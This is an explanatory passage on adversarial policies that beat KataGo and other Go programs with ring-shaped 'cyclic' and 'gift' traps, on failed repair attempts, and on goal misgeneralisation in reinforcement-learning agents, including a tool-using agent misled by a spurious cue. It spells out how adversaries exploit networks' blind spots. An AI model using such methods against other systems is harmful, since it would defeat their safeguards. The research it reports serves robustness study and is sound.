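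In most of the adversary's wins, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture. The adversary's estimate changes much more gradually.

The attack needs space and succeeded only on boards of at least 12 by 12. The adversary's method changed during training. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating KataGo's strongest network without search by trapping large groups that were short of liberties, most of which were not rings. That method almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, the adversary relied mainly on trapping rings, and towards the end of training it learned to prepare captures further in advance.

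Meanwhile, one of KataGo's earliest and weakest networks became harder for the adversary to beat. The analyst noticed that this network made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group under attack. A stronger network makes fewer such moves because they lose points against a normal opponent.

The analyst also examined ten games that the adversary lost. The adversary had built a ring, or almost a ring, in every one. In four games, it had a chance to capture the ring but let KataGo save it, in some cases because it was simulating KataGo without search and did not predict the defence. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement. The moves it used would also have been normal ways to finish a game it was winning, so they don't prove that it had detected the danger.

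### Win rates with more search

The adversary made 600 visits per move in all of these matches.

| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched KataGo | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| KataGo | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| KataGo | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays better than any human once it makes more than 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, they rate it over 600 Elo points above the best human, and a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games out of eleven. They calculated these ratings by chaining results between different programs, which assumes that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat weaker ones. That assumption is reasonable for opponents who try to play well, though the adversary violates it.

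At 10 million visits, KataGo searches nearly 17,000 times as much as the adversary, and a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Because only 50 games were played, the true win rate could be between about 58% and 84%. KataGo ran 1,024 search threads in parallel to finish these games in a reasonable time, which makes its play somewhat weaker than would be expected from the number of visits.

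The adversary loses badly when its trap fails. Of the eight sample games at 10 million visits in *Adversarial policies in Go*, published by the research organisation FAR AI, the adversary won six by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5 points.

Extra search did help KataGo in individual positions. The researchers took ten games that it had lost with 1,600 visits per move and returned to the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, it found a correct move in eight of the ten. These games came from an older adversary, which had trained against at most 256 visits. The final version set deeper traps. In its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 in the older adversary's games. The researchers also gave KataGo 1 billion visits in five positions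 from games it had lost with 1 million, and it chose a losing move in all five.

### A novice, other programs and a human expert

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, played both adversaries. According to FAR AI's *Human games*, he beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White, and the pass adversary by more than 250 points with either colour. The adversaries simulated him as if he were KataGo, which put them at a disadvantage. But the cyclic adversary also played more than 2,300 public games on the Go server KGS, where it reached about 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

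The researchers then ran the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other programs that play better than any human. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, even though it still used KataGo's network to predict their replies. Wang pointed out in an online discussion that a player who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human would be among the 250 best in the world.

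A person who understood the plan did much better. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo and then the strongest program available on KGS. In the game he lost, he also captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. *Man beats machine at Go in human victory over AI*, a Financial Times report, brought the results to a wide audience in February 2023.

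Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and he beat JBXKata005 after giving it nine handicap stones. He used the same plan in all of these games.

| Pelrine's opponent | Inner group in place | Encirclement complete | Resignation or capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | Move 36 | Move 122 | Move 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | Move 61 | Move 156 | Move 199 |
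| JBXKata005 | Move 41 | Move 133 | Move 237 |
| JBXKata005 with nine handicap stones | Move 38 | Move 141 | Move 227 |

Completing the encirclement did not always settle the game. In the handicap game, Pelrine's outer stones had many weaknesses at move 141, and the program could easily have made its ring safe or captured important stones. Leela Zero could also have saved its encircled stones at move 156 by capturing one of the groups around them.

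### Why rings mislead the networks

Wu, KataGo's developer, already knew that programs of this type had trouble with rings. In a post that the forum user luigi quotes in *Ars Technica article about go*, he recalled that when he tested Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo on cyclic groups a couple of years earlier, the programs often misjudged them. He gave a fuller explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explainer posted on LessWrong in early 2023.

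The explanation starts with convolutional networks, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. Information therefore takes many layers to cross a large group. To judge whether the group is safe, the network needs some measure of its liberties, but its inputs show the number only up to three.

Wu suggests that the network learns to count liberties by passing a running total along the stones. At each stone, it adds that stone's own liberties to the total from the east and passes the sum west, and it does the same in the other directions. This gives the right answer in a chain with ends, but in a ring the total comes back to where it started and goes round again. A ring with 6 liberties would seem to have 12 after two circuits and 18 after three, so the network would rate it as safe even when it is about to be captured. Programmers make a similar mistake when they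 write code to explore connected points but forget to mark the ones already visited.

Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they are extremely common and a few layers can cover the whole shape. Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games. Even if only one game in 10,000 contained such a ring, the 56.6 million games behind KataGo's strongest network would include more than 5,000 such games. But Wu argues that a correct method is harder to learn and takes up more of the network's capacity, while a simpler method already works more than 99.9% of the time.

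Several tests support the claim that the ring causes the error. Wu edited misjudged positions so that the surrounding stones still enclosed the inner group but no longer formed a connected ring, and the error disappeared. Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, with the ring closed in one and broken in the other. The difference had almost no effect on the real state of the game, but many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently.

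The researchers also compared the network's internal activity for these pairs. Breaking the ring changed two or three channels in layer 26 across the whole board. Each channel holds one value for every point on the board. Altering a position whose ring was already broken caused no unusual change in the same channels. These channels may only reflect an error that arises earlier in the network.

Some evidence also suggests that the rarity of rings in training games contributed to the misjudgement. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small fraction of its training games from positions with rings, and within two months its evaluations of many such positions had changed dramatically. Wu also found the same misjudgement in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent program based on AlphaZero's design.

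The double counting remains a conjecture, since neither Wu nor Wang and colleagues traced it inside the network. Wu said he was proposing it "without explicit evidence or confirmation". He was more than 70% confident in the broader claim that a convolutional network trained on too few large rings would tend to fail in this way. The explainer doubts that miscounting could fully account for the failure, because KataGo solves simpler problems with liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports his view, since the program fails only when there is a large ring, but his reply doesn't identify the calculation that produces the error.

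It is also unclear how much of the vulnerability comes from convolution and how much from self-play, a question Wang raised in the same discussion. Wu did not know whether a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly, would do any better.

### Finding the attack and carrying it out

Some readers of the explainer disputed that a human had really beaten KataGo. One argued that people had only carried out a strategy that a program had discovered with a large computing budget. The explainer's author said that a chess player who prepares an opening with a computer and then beats Magnus Carlsen has still beaten him. The two sides were describing tasks of very different difficulty, discovering a winning strategy and carrying one out.

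The attack was hard to find. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness. Wu knew that networks misjudged rings, but not that an opponent could make them appear in game after game. Discovering this took about a million training games, equivalent to six years of computation on one V100 processor. It also required a victim that would answer unlimited queries without changing.

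Carrying out the attack is far easier. In *Man beats machine at Go in human victory over AI*, Pelrine called the strategy "not super-difficult" to learn and said that an intermediate player could use it. According to the explainer, however, it requires good general skills, which most readers would lack. Other people have since used the attack to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, but these wins do not establish how weak a player could be and still succeed.

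People can learn the attack because it is a general plan rather than a fixed sequence of moves, which would fail as soon as the program varied its replies. It also works without access to the target program's network. Pelrine learned it from games against KataGo and then used it to beat Leela Zero, so someone could develop an attack on a program that is free to download and use it against one that is not.

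## Attempts to repair the Go programs

Go players can teach a novice to stop the cyclic attack by telling them to capture the small group inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. Programs that play far better than any human have been harder to repair. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs. They examined KataGo networks that had trained on positions with rings, trained a network against one attacker after another, and built a strong Go program without convolution. Each time, they trained a new adversary that beat the repaired program.

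"Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?" treats Go as a favourable case because the program starts out far above human level, its opponent can only make legal moves, and it can resist attacks without playing worse in general. The paper also sets three tests for a successful repair. A person of ordinary skill should not be able to rescue the program's lost games by taking over for a few well-chosen moves. Training an adversary should take a large share of the computation used to train the program. Giving the program more search should quickly lower the adversary's win rate.

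### Training on positions with rings

In December 2022, KataGo's developers added rings to its training by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic adversary's games. Go players online then found other arrangements that KataGo misjudged, and the developers added these too, raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. After this training, the original adversary no longer beat KataGo.

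But an attacker can adapt. Wang and colleagues had already retrained their adversary against a KataGo network from May 2023, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues attacked the strongest network of December 2023, which had received more than twice as much of the new training, and found two ways to beat it.

One attack, called the gift attack, does not involve rings. KataGo plays a pointless stone that allows the adversary to capture two stones. KataGo would normally capture one stone in return, but here the ko rule forbids it because it would restore an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary uses the extra move to make a second eye, which saves a group that was dead.

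*Positional adversarial training*, FAR AI's commentary on the games, follows one game. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It offered its first gift at move 206, when the adversary could not yet exploit it, and repeated the mistake several times. At move 263 the adversary made one eye at the top of the board, so another gift there would bring its group back to life. KataGo made that gift at move 344 and a similar one on the left side at move 366, and lost by 10.5 points.

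The mistake is strange because KataGo trained under this ko rule and has an input that marks forbidden moves. Even without the rule, the gift would gain nothing. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, though Tseng and colleagues rate this network as already superhuman at 64. More search made the attack much less effective. KataGo's developer later found that older networks also misjudged the positions.

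The other attack was a new version of the cyclic one. Tseng and colleagues took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it against a series of KataGo networks released between August and December. The retrained adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It built almost the same shape inside the ring in every game, and the researchers suspect that KataGo's new training had made many other shapes ineffective.

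In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training data. Against KataGo's May 2024 network, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. But after another 293 days of computing on one V100 processor, a new cyclic adversary won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its rings were larger and more elongated than the earlier adversary's. The researchers stopped training it while its win rate was still rising, because games against a deeply searching victim had come to require a lot of computation.

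This adversary also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. The adversary trained against that network had won 27%, so its result had understated the network's weakness.

Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur who had learned the original attack, reproduced all three new attacks against the December 2023 network. The gift attack worked for him only at a single visit per move. At 256 and 512 visits, several human attempts set up the right positions, but KataGo offered no gift. The narrower cyclic attack took more than 20 attempts to succeed at 512 visits. Pelrine had to arrange the end of the game so that his last threat to the ring looked like an ordinary, valuable capture elsewhere. The attack with larger rings was easier, and he won with it at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

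### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers could add an attack to the training only after someone had found it. Tseng and colleagues automated both steps, starting from a KataGo network of June 2022 and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, the program played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its results against the adversary stopped improving. The adversary then trained against the improved program. The method needs no hand-written positions, and attacks occur in a much larger share of the games than in KataGo's own training.

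In every round, the program quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training against, and it could still defend against the earlier ones. But it rarely won every game, even though the adversaries played badly by normal standards, and it remained easy to beat when it searched very little.

All the adversaries used rings, but the stones inside them changed from round to round. One built a very large inner group, others built small ones with several ko fights, and the last made a diamond of four stones. These differences hardly matter to a person, since the same defence works against all of them. But each new version beat a program that had learned to stop the previous ones, though some won only when the program searched very little.

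After the ninth round, the last adversary won 59% of games against the final program at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also report a win rate of 90%, which must apply to a shallower search.

This adversary had developed alongside the program, so the researchers also trained two others that had not played against any of the program's intermediate versions. One started from an early stage of the original adversary's training, before it had learned to use rings, and learned to use them again. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. The other started from the finished cyclic adversary and won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

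*Iterated adversarial training*, also from FAR AI, describes how the adversary with the 81% win rate traps the program. The adversary leads it to build rings containing bamboo joints, a shape in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. This is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays in one half of the gap, the defender plays in the other. The adversary surrounds the ring and then threatens to cut a joint. Instead of capturing any of several exposed stones, the program defends the joint, which uses up one of the ring's last liberties, and it loses the whole ring on the next move.

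The adversary with the 91% win rate begins by passing for several moves, and the researchers could not determine why. When the adversary plays Black, the program could pass too and win immediately on komi, but one of KataGo's default settings prevents this. Changing the setting defeats this adversary, though Tseng and colleagues expect that training an adversary against the program with the setting changed would have produced some other cyclic attack.

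The repair weakened the program in ordinary play. The June 2022 network, which had no adversarial training, won 66% of games against the final program with both at 4,096 visits. Over nine rounds, training the program took 282 V100 GPU days, while training the adversaries took 5,114.

In rounds five, six and eight, the adversaries did poorly against the programs they were training against, which made those programs look robust. The ninth adversary later beat all of those programs at high visits. The earlier adversaries had probably got stuck refining a poor version of the attack, so their failure was weak evidence that the programs were safe.

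### Replacing the convolutional network

Wu attributed the success of the original attack to convolution. The programs known to be vulnerable all used, or probably used, convolutional networks, which gave this explanation some support. To test it, Tseng and colleagues kept KataGo's inputs, outputs and self-play method but replaced the layers in between with a vision transformer. This network divides the board into patches of two points by two and passes information between all the patches in each layer.

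No one had previously trained a professional-level Go program of this kind. The researchers trained this one only on its own games, so it could not have copied KataGo's misjudgements. Training took 563 V100 GPU-days, a small fraction of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers estimated its Elo rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits, just below the highest rating any human had reached, and above that record with 65,536 visits.

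According to *Vision transformer*, FAR AI's account of the experiment, the program won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other after a complicated corner sequence called the flying dagger put it behind early. KataGo's developers had corrected the same weakness by adding hand-made positions to its training, but the new program's training did not include them. An ordinary opponent with no adversarial training had exposed this gap. The same opponent agreed to avoid the sequence in a rematch and lost.

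The transformer did not remove the weakness to rings. The original adversary, without further training, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After 409 V100 days of retraining, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits, and Pelrine also beat the program at that setting with a ring. The retraining alone used nearly three-quarters as much compute as the victim's training, so the result is evidence about the cause of the weakness rather than about how little compute an attacker needs to exploit it.

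The adversary trained against the transformer also beat a small convolutional network trained much like the transformer, so it wasn't relying on a quirk of transformers. Both networks became vulnerable early in training and grew more so as they got stronger. At equal strength, the transformer may have been slightly less vulnerable.

Tseng and colleagues doubt that adding a few more layers to the 16-layer transformer would help. If it lost because it had too few layers to analyse a whole board, it should do better on small boards, where the rings are shorter. But the adversary still beat it on a 13 by 13 board, and it misjudged a hand-built ring on an 11 by 11 board. The researchers do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would help.

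### How far the defences generalised

The table summarizes the main results. The compute column covers all of an adversary's training, including that of any earlier adversary it started from. Measured this way, the original cyclic adversary used 10% as much compute as KataGo's training. Wang and colleagues gave 14% because they used a lower estimate of KataGo's total.

| Repaired program | New attack | Program's visits | Attack's win rate | Attack's compute, as share of program's |
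|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, fixed inner shape | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, fixed inner shape | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger rings | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger rings | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, diamond inside | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
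| After nine rounds | Cyclic, bamboo joints | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, bamboo joints | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The programs learned to handle the attacks in their training data but did not learn the general idea behind them. The defended programs' play still depended on whether the stones inside the ring formed a square or a diamond, even after training on many thousands of positions in which the ring decided the game. That difference should not affect a network that has learned why a ring is in danger.

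Adversarial training, which trains a system on attacks or positions taken from them, still made attacks harder. No new adversary matched the original's 97% win rate at 4,096 visits. But the improvement came mainly at deep search. The adversary that used bamboo joints was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 V100 GPU-days of training, less than the original adversary had needed to learn to beat the undefended KataGo.

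The bamboo-joint adversary then stopped improving and never learned to beat the program at high visits. This may be only weak evidence that the program is robust, because the original adversary also made little progress for hundreds of V100 days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The diamond attack won 42% of games against the same program at 65,536 visits, so the program had at least one serious weakness that the bamboo-joint adversary didn't find.

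Tseng and colleagues were somewhat hopeful because defending against any one attack takes few resources. If researchers could find varied attacks faster, they might eventually train a program on enough of them to protect it against the rest. For now, the team's results suggest that attackers have the advantage.

### Architecture, self-play or the game itself

The transformer experiment shows that the weakness can occur without convolution, but architecture may still matter. Tseng and colleagues cite a 2024 study of ResTNet, a network that combines convolution with transformer layers. The study found that ResTNet was more robust than a similar convolutional network on a set of ring positions, though still vulnerable.

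The researchers ruled out convolution as the sole cause and considered self-play a likely one. A program that plays only against an opponent with its own strength and way of reasoning may settle on a method of judging groups that works in those games but fails on ring-shaped groups. They suggested training against a population of different strategies, or using the method behind DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, to search for a strategy no opponent can exploit. With either approach, a program might discover the cyclic attack during training and learn to stop it.

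Self-play better explains how the weakness could have arisen than why it survived the repairs. In the nine-round experiment, the program played nearly a fifth of its new games against an opponent that built rings, yet it still failed against the next variation of the attack. Tseng and colleagues left open the possibility that the problem lies in deep learning more generally.

Wu emphasised the game's complexity in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. This time his example of a misleading shortcut concerned eyes rather than liberties. Players can usually tell whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is normally false, so the opponent can eventually force the defender to fill it. But a ring can live with two eyes that look false by this test, because its stones are connected the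 long way round. This also confuses human players at first.

Wu said that added examples had corrected the vast majority of the positions KataGo used to misjudge, but he considered the underlying problem unsolved. A race between groups can involve shared liberties, eyes of different sizes, ko fights and sometimes three or four groups at once. Training can cover most combinations of these features, but some large ring with an unusual mix of them will still defeat the network.

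The results on small boards fit this view, since a smaller game leaves fewer situations for training to miss. On 7 by 7 and 8 by 8 boards, where KataGo already plays close to perfectly, the adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained won some games, but by ordinary play. The adversaries' characteristic attacks appeared only on boards of 11 by 11 or larger.

Complexity cannot be the whole explanation, though, because people play the same game. Tseng and colleagues judged that an amateur can defend against these attacks almost every time, and Wu observed that people usually understand the idea after a few examples. Whatever the cause, the networks need far more examples than people do to learn what a ring is.

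### Cohen's case for explicit logic

In *The weakness of AI Go programs and what it means*, the programmer Bram Cohen attributes the fault to the separation between the network's intuition and the search's exact logic. Human players combine the two by working out a local fight, drawing a conclusion such as "this group needs five more moves", and using it to revise their judgement of the whole board. Cohen argues that current Go programs have no way to do this.

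Suppose that in a capturing race, a ring has ten liberties that the attacker can fill in any order. A person can simply count them, but a search faces 3,628,800 possible orders. Even if it recognises when different orders lead to the same position, it still has 1,024 combinations of filled and empty points to consider, before counting the defender's replies. Cohen argues that only the total matters, and that plain lookahead has no way to use that fact.

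Cohen also proposed smaller patches for the other attacks. Before passing, a program could check who would win if the opponent passed as well. Against the gift attack, the search could lower the score of a line in which the program tries to repeat a position and the rules stop it. He acknowledged that this patch would have to handle legitimate ko fights, where such attempts are part of good play.

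Cohen somewhat overstates the separation. KataGo's network already receives the results of some exact calculations, including which stones a ladder can capture and which areas are provably safe. Another input could give each connected group's exact number of liberties, instead of stopping at three. Adding it would also test Wu's conjecture that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once. But a liberty count would not settle races that depend on eyes or ko, so it would provide only part of the connection Cohen wants.

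The solver that Shih and colleagues built for life-and-death problems offers some support for Cohen's view, since it proved the right answer where its network rated the wrong one as almost certain. However, the solver worked on puzzles with a stated goal, and Cohen did not test a program of his own. His larger prediction remains open. He expects that a better combination of intuition and logic would play far better than today's programs with far less computing.

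### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has changed considerably since Tseng and colleagues tested it. According to the update log on KataGo's training site, version 1.16.0, released in April 2025, began storing extra data for research into better search and added support for boards up to 50 by 50. In March and April 2026, outside contributors supplied two stronger convolutional networks, and the project began using the larger one for self-play.

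The move to transformers followed within months. KataGo version 1.16.5, released in May 2026, included experimental code for training transformers, but the playing program could not yet use them. Version 1.17.0 made this possible on 29 July, and the developers described the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. The main training run received its first transformers on 25 August. In mid-September the developers reported that training was going well but that a fault in it was probably still limiting the new networks.

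These notes describe strength, speed and bug fixes, but report no tests against rings or gifts. The site's ratings do not show whether the programs resist these traps, because they come from games between KataGo networks, which are not designed to trap one another. The top professional Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo in a 2026 handicap match, but apparently without using such a trap.

Nobody appears to have published an attack trained against the 2026 transformers, so their robustness is unknown. The vision transformer experiment gives reason to doubt that the new architecture is enough by itself. But that program was much weaker and had no special training on ring positions, which KataGo's training has included since 2022. The most recent KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. They left out the larger networks that KataGo began releasing that month because running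 them would have required further changes to their software.

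## What happens when the game itself is changed

Changing the game can also make a game-playing system fail, even when nobody is trying to beat it. The attacks on KataGo did not change the board or the rules, but other researchers have changed the colours on the screen, the available moves or the behaviour of a computer-controlled opponent. Such changes test whether a system learned the task its designers intended or something that only coincided with it in training.

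### Why a high score can hide the wrong lesson

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, tries out actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. In almost every training maze, the cheese is in the top-left corner. In those mazes, a mouse that heads for the cheese makes the same moves and earns the same reward as one that heads for the corner, so the two can be told apart only in a maze where the cheese is somewhere else.

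Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training can miss the difference if such mazes are rare. Suppose total reward in a maze lies between 0 and 1, and a share *α* of the training mazes have the cheese outside the corner. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses nothing in the ordinary mazes and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average reward is at most *α* below the best possible. In practice, training stops somewhat short of the best score. If it can stop at any average within *ε* of the best, and *α* is no larger than *ε*, it can end with the corner-seeking mouse.

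After training, the mouse may face a different mix of mazes, with the cheese away from the corner in a share *β* of them. If it loses more than *C* in each of those mazes, its average score falls more than *βC* below the best possible. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, and training stops once the mouse is within 0.02 of the best score. A corner-seeking mouse is at most 0.01 short, which is within that limit. If the share then rises to 90% and the mouse loses more than 0.8 in each of those mazes, it ends up more than 0.72 short.

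The proof shows only that this outcome is possible. Which kind of mouse training produces depends on which behaviour the network learns more easily.

In an experiment in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent learned to balance a pole using twelve numbers, four that described the physical state and eight that only correlated with reward. The agent scored between 416 and 490 under training conditions. When the researchers replaced the eight extra numbers with random noise, it scored between 14 and 23, although the four numbers it needed were still available. Some of that drop may come from the noise itself, which disturbs a network more than a missing input would.

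### Breakout and the coin

In 2017, Kansky and colleagues described an early case in the Atari game Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents that had learned the game failed when the researchers moved the paddle to a different position on the screen.

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a game in which the coin they had to collect always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still ran to the end of the level instead of going to the coin.

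The Breakout agents lost their skill when the game changed, while the coin agents kept theirs but used it to reach the wrong place. Researchers call the coin agents' failure goal misgeneralisation. *HackAtari* (2024) uses the term more broadly, for agents that rely on any superficial correlation in their training. It introduces 50 variations on 16 Atari games to test for this, since the standard games have none.

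### Atari games made easier

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) expanded HackAtari to more than 200 variations. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari changes a game by overwriting values in the console's memory while it runs.

Most of the variations make a game easier or change only its appearance. Earlier tests often made games harder, so an agent that failed might only have lacked an extra skill the harder game required. An agent that fails an easier game may never have had the skill its original score suggested.

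The researchers tested six kinds of deep reinforcement learning agent on 17 games and 32 variations. The agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames each, or about 926 hours at the console's 60 frames per second. For each setting, the researchers ran 30 episodes, ten with each of three random seeds, and averaged the middle half of the scores.

The researchers also recruited people online to play 15 of the games, each with one variation, and analysed the results of 128 players. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes.

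### Pong with an opponent that stands still

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the final score is the difference in points, from −21 to 21. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to match the ball's height, so an agent can return the ball by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

The "lazy enemy" variation breaks this connection. The computer's paddle returns the ball, then stays still until the agent has hit the ball back. The ball moves as before, so a player who watches it should have no more trouble than usual.

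PPO, a widely used training method, produced an agent that scored 18 in the original game and −15 in the altered one. Random play scores about −20.6 in both. To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues calculate the change relative to random play:

change = ((M′ − R′) − (M − R)) / |M − R|

*M* and *R* are the player's score and the random-play score in the original game, and *M′* and *R′* are the corresponding scores in the altered game. For PPO, this gives (5.6 − 38.6) / 38.6, a loss of about 85%.

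The human players' average score rose from −15.2 to −12.2, a gain of 55% by the same formula. But that is only 3 points, the uncertainty ranges of the two averages overlap, and the players were still losing badly. The study therefore shows that people coped with the change, but not that it helped them.

A method called IMPALA did much better than PPO, with its score falling only from 9 to 6. Two versions of PPO that received images showing little besides the game's objects scored 12. Training on Pong therefore does not always make a system depend so heavily on the opponent's paddle. This dependence is hard to detect from outside because maps of the image regions that influence PPO's choices highlight the ball as well as both paddles.

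Pong's rules allow a player to stand still while the ball travels, so an opponent who knew about the cue could beat PPO this way. The strategy came from working out how the computer's paddle moves, without training an attacker.

### Results in other games

The table gives average scores before and after the change.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
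| Frostbite, ice blocks aligned and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Boxing, player in red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| Asterix, different character | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 | 1,358 → 20,384 |
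| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People's average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell in Ms. Pac-Man and slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars that constantly chase the player. Even IMPALA, which handled the changes best overall, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. Blüml and colleagues suggest that several features of its training might explain its advantage, but they did not test them separately.

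The paper's title claims more than these results support. After the changes to Pong and Breakout, IMPALA still scored higher than the human players, who had practised for less than an hour. The agents adapted poorly to the changes, though some improved in individual games such as Asterix.

### Whether failing an altered game is a defect

Blüml and colleagues argue that the altered Atari games demand no new skill, so it is fair to fault agents for failing at them, even though the agents trained to score points in one fixed game. An agent that had learned to jump between moving blocks of ice should also manage when the blocks stand still. A chess program asked to play draughts, by contrast, would need to learn a different game.

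This answer works well for Frostbite and Pong, where the change doesn't affect how points are earned. It is weaker for Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo can earn points by punching monkeys as well as by reaching her joey. Blüml and colleagues observe that the agents tend to fight the monkeys rather than rescue the joey, because they had learned to earn points and the scoring did not prioritize the rescue. Removing the monkeys makes the game safer but also removes the source of points the agents relied on.

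Colour changes raise a different problem. PPO received its images in greyscale, so a red paddle that stands out to a person may have been faint in the agent's input. Another version of PPO received masks that marked where the objects were. It scored 96 in Boxing both before and after the colour change, and in Breakout it scored 259 before and 256 after. The masks protected it against new colours, but it had not learned to look for another way to score, and its score in Kangaroo still fell from 8,425 to 0 when the enemies disappeared.

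The comparison with people also has weaknesses. Everyone played the altered game last, and no group continued with the original, so practice may account for some of the improvement. People could keep learning during the final 15 minutes, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. People also received written instructions, and the paper's example, for a game about crossing a road, mentions that the cars have stopped. But these weaknesses don't explain why PPO's score in Pong fell from 18 to −15.

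Blüml and colleagues attribute people's flexibility partly to what they already know, such as how objects move and what other players want. This would support the view that narrow systems fail because they lack context, but the experiment did not test which knowledge made people more flexible.

### Which cues agents learn

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a system's training history can predict which cue it will follow. They trained agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. An agent earned the same reward whether it was looking for red things, crosses or both. Twelve agents trained on one object, and another 96 trained on two, one after the other. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded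 which object it reached first.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Giving each object a single score let the researchers predict an agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of held-back pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. The cross had the strongest influence and black the weakest.

Agents kept their goals from the first stage of training after the second, even when the new reward was unrelated to them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned less about the second goal's new features. For example, an agent that has learned to go to crosses has little need to learn about the color black when it then trains on black crosses. An agent that can already earn the reward by following one cue may therefore not learn a better one.

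*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports a similar effect in an agent that answers questions by searching the web or running Python code. In training, factual questions came with a pair of empty answer tags and usually required a search, while mathematical questions required code. When the researchers added the tags to a mathematical question, the agent searched the web. The paper measures reliance on such a cue as the error on the worst group of questions minus the average error.

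### Taking moves away from a player

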